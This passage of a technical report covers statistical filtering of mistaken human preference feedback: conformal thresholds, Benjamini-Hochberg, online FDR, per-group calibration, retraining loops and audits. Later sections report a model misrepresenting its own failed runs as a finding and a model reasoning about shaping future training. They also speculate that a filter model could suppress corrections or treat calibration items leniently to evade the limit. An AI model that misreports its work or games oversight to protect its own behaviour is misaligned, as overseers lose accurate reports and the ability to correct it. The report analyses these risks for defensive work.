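With 20 annotators, the filter can reject almost nothing, however many comparisons each contributes. *Conformal Prediction* (2024), in a review of such methods, describes another option, which is to draw one item from each person and use the ordinary procedure, but that leaves only 20 items. A developer with a fixed reviewing budget should therefore verify a few comparisons from each of many people.

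Mallick and colleagues also cover the case where a few of the new person's items are already available. Their method uses some of these to adjust the scores to that person and adds the rest to the calibration data. A pipeline could do this with an annotator's first verified comparisons, so that it would penalize the annotator less for an unusual but consistent taste.

Clustering within the incoming batch is a separate problem. The BH proofs require genuine items to be independent, a condition that fails if one person supplied thousands of them. If that person has sincere but unusual preferences, the filter may reject hundreds of their choices together, and the share of wrong rejections in that batch can be far above the average.

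### Deliberate manipulation

Public feedback sites attract people who want to influence the result, and they can exploit BH because its cut-off depends on every p-value in the batch. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) find in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* that altering a few test scores, or even one, can under some conditions push the FDR far above its limit. The effect is weaker when BH rejects many items, so small batches and batches with few clear mistakes are the most vulnerable.

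A developer can check for this weakness by leaving out a few items at a time and rerunning BH. If the number of rejections changes sharply, the result depends too much on those items. A fixed threshold from the calibration set avoids the problem because one person's submissions cannot change whether the filter rejects someone else's. However, it gives up BH's limit on the share of rejections that are wrong.

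## Groups and unexpected corrections that an average guarantee does not protect

A filter can keep its overall false rejection rate at 5% and still discard nearly a third of one group's genuine feedback. Suppose a batch contains 80,000 genuine comparisons, 8,000 of them from one group. If the filter rejects 32% of that group's genuine comparisons and 2% of the rest, it wrongly rejects 2,560 from the group and 1,440 from everyone else. The total is 4,000, or 5% of the genuine comparisons. The group supplied 10% of the genuine feedback but accounts for 64% of the false rejections.

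This can happen with an ordinary filter. If the scores are normally distributed, the tenth's genuine comparisons only have to score about 1.6 standard deviations lower than the rest. A larger calibration set doesn't help, because it only brings the overall rate closer to 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that the conformal guarantee applies to a weighted average over groups, so some groups can exceed the limit if others stay below it. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medical predictions that hold for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

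### Why false rejections concentrate on surprising feedback

Reward-model filters score an item by how improbable it is under a model, and filters for image labels often do the same. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) describes a widely adopted rule that treats items with a low training loss, meaning those whose labels have a high probability under the model, as likely to be clean. Genuine items are therefore most at risk of rejection when they contradict the model's predictions, either because the items are rare or because the model has learned something false.

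*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports an extreme case. Researchers corrupted about 20% of the labels in a set of skin images dominated by one class, then tested Co-teaching, which trains on low-loss items. It kept almost all the correctly labelled images in the largest class but soon discarded every correctly labelled image in two small classes, and the resulting model recognised nothing in either. Correct labels in those two classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the collection.

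The researchers also removed images from a nearly balanced set of tissue images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. Co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class of the original set. On the reduced set, it still had higher overall accuracy but did worse than ordinary training on the small classes. Both experiments used artificial label noise.

Reward models show smaller gaps between dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to rewrite 1,843 RewardBench comparisons in African American Language, a variety of English, then checked how often 17 reward models agreed with the recorded preferences. Agreement fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 models. One model agreed with 82% of the original preferences and 75% of the rewritten ones, so a filter that rejected every choice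 it disagreed with would discard 18% and 25% respectively. Some of the gap may come from awkward phrasing, since speakers of the dialect had rated part of the software's output as only moderately natural.

### Corrections of faults that the filter shares

The same mechanism threatens feedback that corrects a model's faults. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The filter is most suspicious of choices that strongly contradict its own model.
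2. That model shares some faults with the system in training, often because both learned from similar data.
3. A choice that corrects a shared fault contradicts the filter's model.
4. Therefore, the filter tends to reject genuine corrections of shared faults before it rejects other genuine feedback.

Calibration changes how many genuine items the filter rejects, but not which ones it rejects first. Suppose both models favour flattery, and in 3% of genuine comparisons people chose a frank answer over a flattering one. Under a 5% limit, the filter could reject all of these and about 2% of the other genuine comparisons. The remaining data would contain choices for flattery and none against it, so training would strengthen the bias towards flattery.

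Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, found several faults that models share. They rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or more like lists, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs for each feature. Four reward models trained on the same data disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time on average, and more than half the time for vagueness and jargon. Three general-purpose language models used as judges, including GPT-4o, chose the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Newer models may have different faults.

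The same work suggests that corrections are worth keeping. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on comparisons in which the rewritten response lost, the models' average rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. A filter built on the original models would have flagged many of those comparisons as suspicious.

A filter may share fewer faults with the system in training if it uses a different kind of model. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested models on Arabic comments that people had labelled as sexist or not. GPT-5.6 Terra too often classed religious advice about modesty as sexist, while smaller models trained on the labels missed implicit sexism. Their overall scores were fairly close. However, the models made more errors on comments that divided the annotators, so changing the filter's model would not protect contested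 feedback from being wrongly rejected.

### The case for rejecting surprising feedback

Surprising feedback also contains the highest share of mistakes. In the earlier batch with 20,000 mistakes and scores two standard deviations apart, a filter with a 5% limit rejects about 12,800 mistaken comparisons and 4,000 genuine ones, so mistakes make up 76% of the rejections, compared with 20% of the batch. Exempting every surprising choice from rejection would therefore disable the filter.

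Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, accept both arguments. They started with a "global" reward model that agreed with 52% of the choices made by people in Mexico and 64% of those in South Africa, with five other countries in between. To train a model for each country, they kept the choices that contradicted the global model, because these seemed the most distinctive. But they also reasoned that a larger contradiction is more likely to be an error, so they gave each comparison a weight of

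$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

where the scores *r* come from the global model and β controls how quickly the weight falls. If β is 1, a choice of a response that trails by one point gets 37% of the normal weight, and one that trails by three points gets 5%.

Models trained only on the contradicting choices, at full weight, agreed with 46.9% of test choices on average. The global model agreed with 58.6%, and models trained on all of a country's choices agreed with 62.1%. Applying the weights to the contradicting choices raised agreement from 46.9% to 62.7%. These results don't show that the strongest contradictions were errors, because a model trained only on cases where the global model was wrong may learn to reverse that model's judgements everywhere, even if every choice was genuine.

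*When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, also limits the influence of minority choices, but Munir and colleagues criticise methods that mistake differing views for errors.

### What evidence would decide between them

A developer needs to know what share of surprising choices are genuine corrections, and how harmful it is to lose one compared with keeping a mistake. To estimate the share, reviewers could take a random sample of the most surprising choices, check the facts without using the filter's model, and ask the annotators to choose again with their first answers hidden. If 30 of 200 turn out to be genuine, the share is 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. If the two errors are equally harmful, the filter should reject these choices, because the break-even tolerance is 50% and fewer than that are genuine. If losing a genuine correction is nine times as harmful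 as keeping a mistake, the tolerance is 10% and the filter should keep them.

A developer could estimate the value of verified corrections by training one model with them and one without, then testing both for the fault the corrections address rather than on a benchmark of average performance.

A better score could also distinguish more unexpected corrections from mistakes. *An Adaptive Data cleaning Framework for Noisy Label Detection* (2026) warns that a threshold on difficulty alone may discard informative hard items along with corrupted ones. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracks how a model's predictions change during training, and recovers some correct labels that a loss threshold would reject. On preference data, this method might keep a correction that many annotators make, because the model could gradually learn it from the other examples, but it would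 probably not keep one that only a single person makes.

### An early result on overriding people

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a related problem mathematically. At each step, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot can obey or do something else. Its goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, which it has to infer from the orders. The person tends to order better actions but sometimes slips, so that

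$$P(\text{order } a) \propto e^{Q(a)/\beta}$$

where *Q(a)* is the action's value to the person and a higher β means more slips. With two actions and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, and the robot has to learn the weights.

If the robot's model is correct, acting on its average estimate of the weights the person gives to each feature is never worse in expectation than always obeying, and it is better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. But it can be worse than obeying if the model lacks a feature the person cares about. In simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot.

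A filter that rejects a comparison overrides a person in much the same way. It can improve the data if its reward model is right, but if the model omits something people value, the filter will classify judgments based on that value as errors. The result doesn't show how often real reward models have such gaps.

Milli and colleagues also designed a check for missing features. A robot that uses the weights under which the orders are most probable should nearly always be able to explain a single order. The robot therefore obeys for the first ten rounds and counts how many of those orders it can explain individually. If it can't explain nearly all of them, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were.

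A developer could adapt the idea by training the filter's model on some verified corrections and testing it on others of the same kind, since a large model can memorise the ones it was trained on. If the model still rates the test corrections as implausible, the filter should not reject that kind of feedback automatically.

### Separate calibration for each group

Group-conditional conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction, gives each group its own threshold:

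1. Divide feedback into groups that don't overlap, before looking at the calibration scores.
2. Sort the verified genuine items into the same groups.
3. Calculate each incoming item's conformal p-value from the calibration items in its own group only, and reject the item if the p-value is at most 0.05.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this method stays within the limit on average in every group, because exchangeable items remain exchangeable within a group. In the example at the start of this section, the tenth would lose about 400 genuine comparisons instead of 2,560. The rest would lose up to 3,600, so the total could still be 4,000.

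A separate guarantee for each group requires more verification, because every group needs at least 19 verified genuine items for a 5% cut-off. Nineteen is also too few for a stable rate. If the items are independent, about one group in seven would have a true rate of false rejection above 10%. Twenty groups need at least 380 verified items in total, or nearly 20,000 if each group has 999. Reviewers also need to sample by group when some groups are small, because a random sample of all items will contain few from those groups.

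Some comparisons belong to several groups, such as Spanish prompts and medical prompts. The developer can calculate a p-value for each group and use the largest. The filter then rejects a comparison only if it looks unusual in every group it belongs to. This keeps the 5% limit for each group, but the filter catches fewer mistakes.

Groups can also depend on the annotator's choice. For example, the developer could treat the 16,800 surprising choices below the 5% threshold as a group and let the filter reject only 5% of the genuine ones. The filter would then reject 200 genuine choices instead of 4,000, but it would catch only about 4,200 mistakes instead of 12,800.

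### False discovery limits within groups

A limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) also allows errors to be concentrated in one group. If 1,000 of a filter's 10,000 rejections are wrong, 900 of those errors could fall in a group with only 1,000 rejections. Developers can avoid this by calculating p-values and running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) separately within each group. If the genuine items are independent, this limits the FDR in every group.

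BH needs far more than 19 verified items per group, because its minimum number of rejections applies to each group. In a group of 1,000 comparisons at a 10% level, that minimum is 500 with 19 verified items and 50 with 199. When BH is applied to each group separately, the FDR limit holds for each group but not necessarily for the whole batch, just as when a developer splits a batch into smaller ones.

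### Exemptions and human review

Some feedback may be too important to reject automatically, such as a report that a response could help someone hurt themselves. To exempt it, the developer can:

1. Write down which reports qualify.
2. Identify them with a button that annotators press, or from the prompt, rather than with the filter's own model, which may overlook reports of its own faults.
3. Keep these reports or send them to a reviewer, whatever their suspicion scores.

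If 2% of 100,000 comparisons are exempt and a fifth of those are mistaken, 400 mistakes bypass the filter. On a public site, people who want to influence training could also misuse the button, so the developer should watch for a sudden rise in exempt feedback.

Human review can cover other rejections that would do serious harm if they were wrong. The filter sets the item aside, and a reviewer judges the pair without seeing the annotator's choice or the filter's verdict. The verdict is hidden because, as Munir and colleagues report, people who check a machine's suggestions tend to confirm plausible ones rather than make the effort to disagree. The item returns to the data if the reviewer agrees with the annotator or can't decide. If reviewers checked every rejection in the tenth with the 32% loss rate and restored three quarters of the genuine items, the loss would fall to 8%. But reviewers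 who share the model's misconception will confirm its errors.

### Why no method can protect every item

A developer might want every genuine comparison to have at most a 5% chance of rejection, whatever its subject. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if prompts vary so much that no particular one can be expected to recur, no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Their theorem implies that a filter with this guarantee would have at most a 5% chance of rejecting any comparison, genuine or mistaken. It would therefore catch at most 5% of mistakes, which is no better than deleting 5% of comparisons at random.

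Suppose two populations of annotators differ only on one extremely rare prompt, and in one of them every genuine choice on that prompt is the response that the filter rates as surprising. A calibration set of 999 comparisons will almost certainly not include the prompt, so it can't be used to tell the two populations apart. To meet its guarantee for both, the filter must accept the surprising choice at least 95% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other prompt and choice.

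*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that the difficulty remains even for some weaker guarantees. Barber and colleagues studied one that covers every possible group above a certain size, including groups nobody has named. Reducing the overall limit from 5% to 0.5% is a simple way to protect every group that makes up at least a tenth of genuine feedback. Even if all the false rejections fell on one such group, it would lose at most 5% of its genuine feedback. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, no method can do substantially better than this simple approach without assumptions about the data.

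The table shows the cost of this approach when scores for genuine and mistaken items are two standard deviations apart.

| Groups protected at 5% | Overall limit | Fewest verified items that allow a rejection | Mistakes caught with a large calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None separately | 5% | 19 | 64% |
| Any group of at least 10% | 0.5% | 199 | 28% |
| Any group of at least 1% | 0.05% | 1,999 | 10% |

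Barber and colleagues find that better methods are possible for a restricted set of groups, such as patients with similar characteristics. A developer who defines groups in advance can therefore protect them with reasonable tradeoffs, but an unexpected correction may not belong to any of those groups.

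## Feedback that keeps arriving and filters trained on their own output

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) needs a complete batch, but a public chatbot receives feedback every day. A developer who trains on that feedback overnight or pays annotators each evening can't later revise decisions about which feedback to reject. Running BH on each day's feedback limits the false discovery rate (FDR) for each day, but not necessarily for the whole month.

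### A budget that rejections refill

Online procedures decide on each item as it arrives and limit the FDR at every point in the stream. They developed from alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008. The filter starts with a small allowance for error. Each test uses some of it, and each rejection adds some back, because a filter that has rejected more items can make more wrong rejections while keeping the same percentage of rejections wrong.

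LORD++, a version from 2017, sets the threshold for item *t* at

$$\alpha_t = s_0\gamma_t + (\alpha - s_0)\gamma_{t-\tau_1} + \alpha\gamma_{t-\tau_2} + \alpha\gamma_{t-\tau_3} + \dots$$

Here α is the level, $s_0$ is the starting budget, and $\tau_j$ is the position of the *j*th rejection. The first rejection adds α − $s_0$ to the budget, and each later one adds α. The γ values are shares that add up to 1 and determine how quickly the filter spends the starting budget and each addition. The table uses α = 0.1, $s_0$ = 0.05, and shares that halve (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ...).

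| Item | p-value | Threshold | Decision | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.025 | Keep | 0.025 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0125 | Keep | 0.038 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.006 | Reject | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.028 | Keep | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.014 | Reject | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.057 | Reject | 0.143 |

A genuine item's chance of rejection is at most its threshold, so the sum of the thresholds is an upper limit on the expected number of false rejections. After six items the sum is 0.143, and dividing it by the three rejections gives an estimated error rate of 4.8%. LORD++ always keeps this estimate at or below the target level.

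Items 2 and 6 have the same p-value, but the filter keeps item 2 and rejects item 6 because the budget had grown by the time item 6 arrived. BH would have rejected both. An annotator who loses pay over item 6 could fairly object.

SAFFRON, from 2018, uses the budget more selectively. With its usual setting, testing an item uses none of the budget if its p-value is 0.5 or lower, and twice its threshold otherwise. Genuine items have p-values above 0.5 about half the time, so on average they use as much of the budget as before. Mistaken items rarely have p-values that high, which Storey's correction to BH also relies on, so testing them uses little of the budget.

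Both procedures can exhaust their error budget. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses shares proportional to $1/j^{1.6}$, which fall more gradually than halving. Even so, with a 10% level and a starting budget of 0.05, the LORD++ threshold drops below 0.001 at the seventh comparison if the filter has rejected nothing. A calibration set of 999 items can't give an ordinary conformal p-value below 0.001, so a filter that keeps the first six comparisons will keep every later one. This happens about 70% of the time if 20% of comparisons are mistaken and the scores of mistaken and genuine ones are two standard deviations apart. A calibration set ten times as large only postpones the cutoff to about the 29th comparison.

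### Why a fixed calibration set causes trouble

The proofs for online procedures require that a genuine item's p-value has at most a 1% chance of falling below a 1% threshold, regardless of the filter's earlier decisions. Conformal p-values computed from a fixed calibration set don't meet this requirement, because each decision gives some information about the set.

With 999 calibration items, a genuine item gets a p-value of 0.001 only if it scores below all of them, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Once one genuine item has done so, the probability for the next is 2 in 1,001, about double, because the first result suggests that the lowest calibration score is unusually high. At a threshold of 0.05, the same effect is tiny, raising the probability from 5% to 5.1%. But online thresholds are often very strict, and every rejection refills the budget, so the thresholds rise just when the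 p-values are likely to be too low.

Lu and colleagues solve this by growing the calibration set. After each decision, the filter is told whether the item was genuine and, if it was, adds it to the set. In the example, the next genuine item must now score below 1,000 items, including the one just added. The probability of that is 1 in 1,001, whatever happened earlier. They prove that the p-values of genuine items are then independent, provided ties are broken at random.

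### What the filter gains from learning the truth

Lu and colleagues also use the revealed truth to restore part of the budget. Only genuine items can be falsely rejected, so testing a mistaken item never carried that risk, and the filter can reuse the item's share. Suppose a reviewer finds that item 2 in the table was mistaken. Its 0.0125 returns to the budget and is spread over later items in the same halving shares. Item 3 gets half of it, which doubles its threshold from 0.00625 to 0.0125. The share is returned whether or not the filter caught the mistake.

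A third use of the truth is to choose between scoring models. The filter keeps several models and, for each new item, uses the one that has recently given the lowest p-values to known mistakes. This helps when the kind of mistake changes over time.

They tested versions with all three features on four data sets, with a 30% limit on the FDR. The table gives the share of target items each procedure found.

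| Items to find | Share of the data | Best new version | SAFFRON | LORD++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates who passed a job interview | 69% | 30.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| People with diabetes | 50% | 16.3% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| People with high incomes | 25% | 15.1% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Noisy wing sections | 60% | 68.4% | 13.6% | 1.2% |

The FDR peaked at 22.8%, below the 30% limit. However, the new versions picked the best of three scoring models while the older procedures used one at random for each item, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from refunds. In simulations where every procedure used the same score, the new ones still found more. A 30% limit is loose, and the items to find were more common here than mistakes are in most feedback.

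The proof covers less than the experiments do. It applies to "safe" versions, whose budget refills only after a rejection that turns out to be wrong, and these found fewer items. It also bounds the marginal FDR, not the FDR. The marginal FDR is the expected number of false rejections divided by the expected number of rejections, and it can be much lower than the FDR. If half of all streams end with one wrong rejection and the other half end with 99 correct ones, the marginal FDR is 1% and the FDR is 50%.

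For human feedback, the most demanding assumption is that the filter receives the correct answer for each item before it evaluates the next. In the diabetes example, a doctor's diagnosis might provide that answer. For a comparison, the answer usually comes from a reviewer, and a developer whose reviewers checked every comparison would have little need for a filter.

Partial or late verdicts help less. In simulations with ordinary p-values, the new procedures still found more than the old ones when verdicts arrived 100 items late. When verdicts covered only rejected items, refunds still helped LORD++ but did nothing for SAFFRON, which uses none of its error budget on the items it rejects. A developer also can't update the calibration set from rejected items alone, because the genuine ones among them all have suspicious scores, and a set full of these would make the filter reject almost nothing.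 Reviewing a random sample of the stream avoids that bias, though the independence proof no longer applies.

Genuine items must also be exchangeable over time and independent of their neighbours. But feedback often arrives in sessions, with one annotator judging many pairs in a row. When Lu and colleagues simulated correlated blocks of ten items, SAFFRON and both of their own basic procedures exceeded the FDR limit. Versions that ignored the most recent rejections when refilling the budget stayed within it.

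A new model release breaks exchangeability, because annotators start judging responses unlike any in the calibration set. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method whose main guarantee still holds after such changes. The method makes the threshold much stricter when a rejection proves wrong and slightly looser when one proves right. With a 10% limit, a wrong rejection counts nine times as much as a right one, so the two balance when one rejection in ten is wrong. The adjustments shrink as rejections accumulate.

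This bounds the actual share of wrong rejections over a long stream for any data, but the errors can still cluster in the weeks after a release. In an illustration with 20 photographs and a 10% limit, the method identified eight as cats, one of them wrongly. LORD++, SAFFRON and a version of LORD that uses revealed truth identified none. Twenty photographs are too few to rank the methods, but we would expect the older procedures to identify few or none because their thresholds shrink.

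### When each filter trains the next

A pipeline can also screen the same feedback repeatedly. A filter rejects some comparisons, the developer trains a reward model on the rest, and that model becomes the next filter. In the earlier batch, 8,000 of the 80,000 genuine comparisons came from one group. Suppose every round rejects 32% of that group's remaining genuine comparisons and 2% of everyone else's.

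| Round | Group's comparisons left | Others left | Group's share | False rejection rate in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,000 | 72,000 | 10.0% | |
| 1 | 5,440 | 70,560 | 7.2% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 3,699 | 69,149 | 5.1% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 2,515 | 67,766 | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 1,711 | 66,411 | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 1,163 | 65,082 | 1.8% | 2.8% |

The group loses 85% of its genuine feedback, yet the false rejection rate falls every round because fewer of the people whose feedback the filter tends to wrongly reject remain in the count. A developer who watched only the last column would conclude that the filter was improving.

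The constant rates are a simplification. If neither the scores nor the threshold changed, a second round would reject nothing new, and the group's share would stay at 7.2%. But recalibrating the threshold on the remaining feedback causes further losses even if the scores stay the same. The lowest-scoring genuine items are already gone, so the threshold must rise to reject 5% of those that remain. Five such rounds remove 23% of all genuine feedback. If the scores are normally distributed and never change, the group loses nearly three quarters of its comparisons over those rounds, and its share falls to 3.4%.

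Retraining the filter can make this better or worse. The new reward model trains on fewer of the group's choices, so it may give the remaining ones even lower scores. But a model also gives higher scores to comparisons it has trained on, so the next filter is less likely to reject whatever survived the previous round, including mistakes. No later filter can learn from a genuine correction removed in the first round. Scoring each comparison with a model trained on other comparisons prevents a filter from memorising its earlier decisions, but doesn't restore the comparisons already removed.

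#### Where the calibration set comes from

A calibration set drawn from the survivors gives a valid limit on how much of the remaining genuine feedback the next round will reject, but it doesn't measure how much earlier rounds rejected. Breaking the results down by group would still expose the gap between 32% and 2%, though the evidence would shrink each round. A sample of 999 genuine items would include about 100 from the group at the start of the first round and 25 at the start of the fifth.

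The developer can measure the total loss using a set of feedback collected before any filtering and kept out of training. It runs the set's 999 items through all five filters in order and counts how many survive. In the example, about 15 of the group's 100 items and 813 of the other 899 would remain.

Calibration items need to have passed through the same selection as the feedback the guarantee covers. *CAP* (Bao, Huo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown value. Its simulation reported intervals only for selected items, with a target miss rate of 10%. In one run, ordinary conformal intervals, which ignore the selection, missed the true value 20.95% of the time. CAP's intervals, calibrated on past items that would have passed a matching selection, missed it 7.62% of the time. By the same reasoning, a guarantee about feedback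 that survives filtering should be calibrated on surviving feedback, while a guarantee about all the genuine feedback annotators supplied needs the unfiltered set.

An unfiltered set also lets the developer limit the total share of genuine feedback that the filters reject. If the developer recalibrates each of five filters on this set with a 1% limit, then on average each rejects at most 1% of all genuine feedback, and together they reject at most 5%. This requires the filters to score only feedback they didn't train on, and the set to resemble the original feedback. It also means that each round catches a smaller share of the mistaken feedback. Skywork AI's pipeline had a partial safeguard of this kind, because the team tested each round's reward model on pairs that people had verified.

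### When the filter is related to the model in training

Some pipelines use a general-purpose language model as the filter, which may be the model in training, an earlier version of it, or another model from the same developer. If the filter scores responses in its own style more highly, it is more likely to flag an annotator's choice as mistaken when the annotator prefers a response in a different style.

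Suppose annotators' genuine choices are evenly split between the model's own response and a response from elsewhere, and the choices against the model score one standard deviation lower. A filter allowed to reject 5% of genuine choices overall then rejects 1% of the choices for the model and 9% of those against it. After one round, 52% of the remaining choices favour the model. After five rounds at the same rates, the share rises to 60%.

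Upgrading the filter to a more capable model may not remove this kind of self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

Models can also misjudge their own results. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its staff's jobs. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

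The Epoch tests involved work such as graphic design and research planning, not decisions about which human judgements to discard. A general finding of self-preference also doesn't establish whether the gap in suspicion scores is one standard deviation or a tenth of one, or whether there is a gap when neither response came from the filter's own model. To find out, a developer could take verified genuine choices between a response from the filter's model and one from elsewhere, and compare the false rejection rate when people chose the model's response with the rate when they chose the other.

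A more speculative worry is that a model might filter feedback to shape its own future behaviour. Researchers at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, noticed related reasoning in transcripts of the language model GLM-5.3 (Højmark and Newman, 2026, *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*). The model occasionally reasoned, without prompting, that its actions might become training data and reinforce certain behaviour in later models, and this sometimes affected its decisions. Højmark and Newman think this probably came from reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. The model appeared to believe that it was protecting the goals its developers intended, but Højmark and Newman warn that similar reasoning could preserve bad goals.

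Filtering would give such a model an unusually direct way to influence its successor, because it could reject the comparisons that would change the behaviour it was trying to preserve. The transcripts contain no evidence that GLM-5.3 or any other model has done this. They came from standard behavioural tests, not from filtering, and reasoning about training is very different from selectively discarding human judgements.

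A conformal limit would still restrict a filter with such a motive, because the guarantee holds however the filter produces its scores. But the filter could use its whole 5% allowance to reject the corrections it had the strongest motive to suppress. It could also exceed the limit if it recognised the calibration items and scored them more leniently than incoming feedback, because the two sets would no longer be exchangeable. The developer should therefore put the calibration items in the same format as ordinary feedback, mix the two, and have the filter score them together.

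## Auditing a filter

The limit on a filter's error rate depends on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the filter's output. People have to judge some of the feedback again to find out how often the filter is wrong.

### The basic audit

The developer takes these steps:

1. Write down the definition of genuine feedback, the error rates to measure and the sample sizes.
2. Draw a random sample of rejected items and another of accepted items from the same period.
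3. Shuffle the samples together and remove the filter's scores and decisions, as well as the annotators' original choices.
4. Have people judge every item afresh.
5. Compare the new judgements with the recorded ones and calculate the error rates.

The audit sample includes accepted items partly because auditors who knew that the filter had rejected every item would tend to look for faults. The definition of a mistake determines who should judge the items. Under the default definition, the audit has to send pairs back to the people who first judged them and also have reviewers check the choices against the instructions. The reviewers who built the calibration set should not also run the audit, because any misconception they share has already affected the threshold, and they would confirm the resulting errors.

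Suppose the filter rejects 16,000 of 100,000 comparisons. The developer audits 400 of the rejected comparisons and finds that 100 were genuine. The estimated false discovery proportion is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21 to 30%, so the filter probably rejected between 3,300 and 4,700 genuine comparisons.

An audit that finds no wrong rejections doesn't rule them out. If 1% of the rejections were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). Finding none in 300 therefore means, with 95% confidence, that at most about 1% of rejections are wrong.

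| Rejections audited | 95% interval if a quarter of them are genuine | 95% upper limit if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17–35% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 20–30% | 1.0% |
| 400 | 21–30% | 0.7% |
| 1,600 | 23–27% | 0.2% |

An audit's precision depends on the number of items audited and hardly at all on the size of the batch. An audit of 400 rejections is about as informative for a batch of 16 million as for a batch of 16,000.

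Some audited items will be contested, because the annotator gives a different answer each time or nobody can settle the matter. The developer should report how much these items could change the result. If 100 of the 400 items are genuine, 260 are mistaken and 40 are unsettled, the false discovery proportion in the sample is between 25% and 35%, before allowing for sampling error.

### Why the audit needs accepted items

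A sample of rejected items alone can't give the false rejection rate, because that rate is a share of all genuine feedback, most of which is among the accepted items. The 4,000 genuine comparisons rejected in the example would be 4.5% of all genuine feedback if all 84,000 accepted comparisons were genuine, but 8.7% if only half were.

Let $N_R$ and $N_A$ be the numbers of rejected and accepted items, and let $g_R$ and $g_A$ be the shares of each sample that turn out to be genuine. Then

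$$\text{false rejection rate} = \frac{N_R\,g_R}{N_R\,g_R + N_A\,g_A}$$

$$\text{catch rate} = \frac{N_R(1-g_R)}{N_R(1-g_R) + N_A(1-g_A)}$$

If the developer also audits 400 accepted comparisons and finds 38 mistakes, $g_A$ is 90.5%, which implies about 76,000 genuine comparisons among those accepted. The false rejection rate is 4,000 out of 80,000, or 5% (interval about 4.2 to 5.8%), and the catch rate is 60% (interval about 53 to 67%). Nearly all the uncertainty about the false rejection rate comes from the rejected sample, and nearly all of it about the catch rate comes from the accepted sample, so a developer who mainly wants to know how many mistakes get through should audit more accepted comparisons.

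An interval of 4.2 to 5.8% is compatible with a 5% limit. An interval entirely above 5% would mean that an assumption had failed or that the developer had drawn an unlucky calibration set. With 999 calibration items, the true rate exceeds 6% for about 8% of calibration sets even when every assumption holds. A limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) is harder to check because it applies to an average over batches and calibration sets. One batch in which 25% of rejections are wrong doesn't disprove a 10% limit, but several such batches, each with a fresh calibration set, would be strong evidence against it.

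### Correcting for auditors' mistakes

Auditors also make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of genuine items and 10% of mistaken ones, and 25% of the rejected items are genuine, they will call 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of the rejected items genuine. Their errors inflate the figure because three times as many of the rejected items are mistaken as genuine.

The same errors affect the accepted sample. Without a correction, the developer would estimate a false rejection rate of 6.5% instead of 5%, and a catch rate of 43% instead of 60%.

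Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Let *s* be the chance that an auditor calls a genuine item genuine, and *f* the chance that an auditor calls a mistaken item genuine. Then

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.30 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 25%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula by writing the observed share as the sum of correct and incorrect positive verdicts, then solving for the true share.

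The correction makes the estimate less precise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance when *s* and *f* are themselves estimates. With *p* for the observed share, θ for the true share, *n* for the number of items audited, and $m_1$ genuine and $m_0$ mistaken items used to measure the auditors' errors, it is approximately

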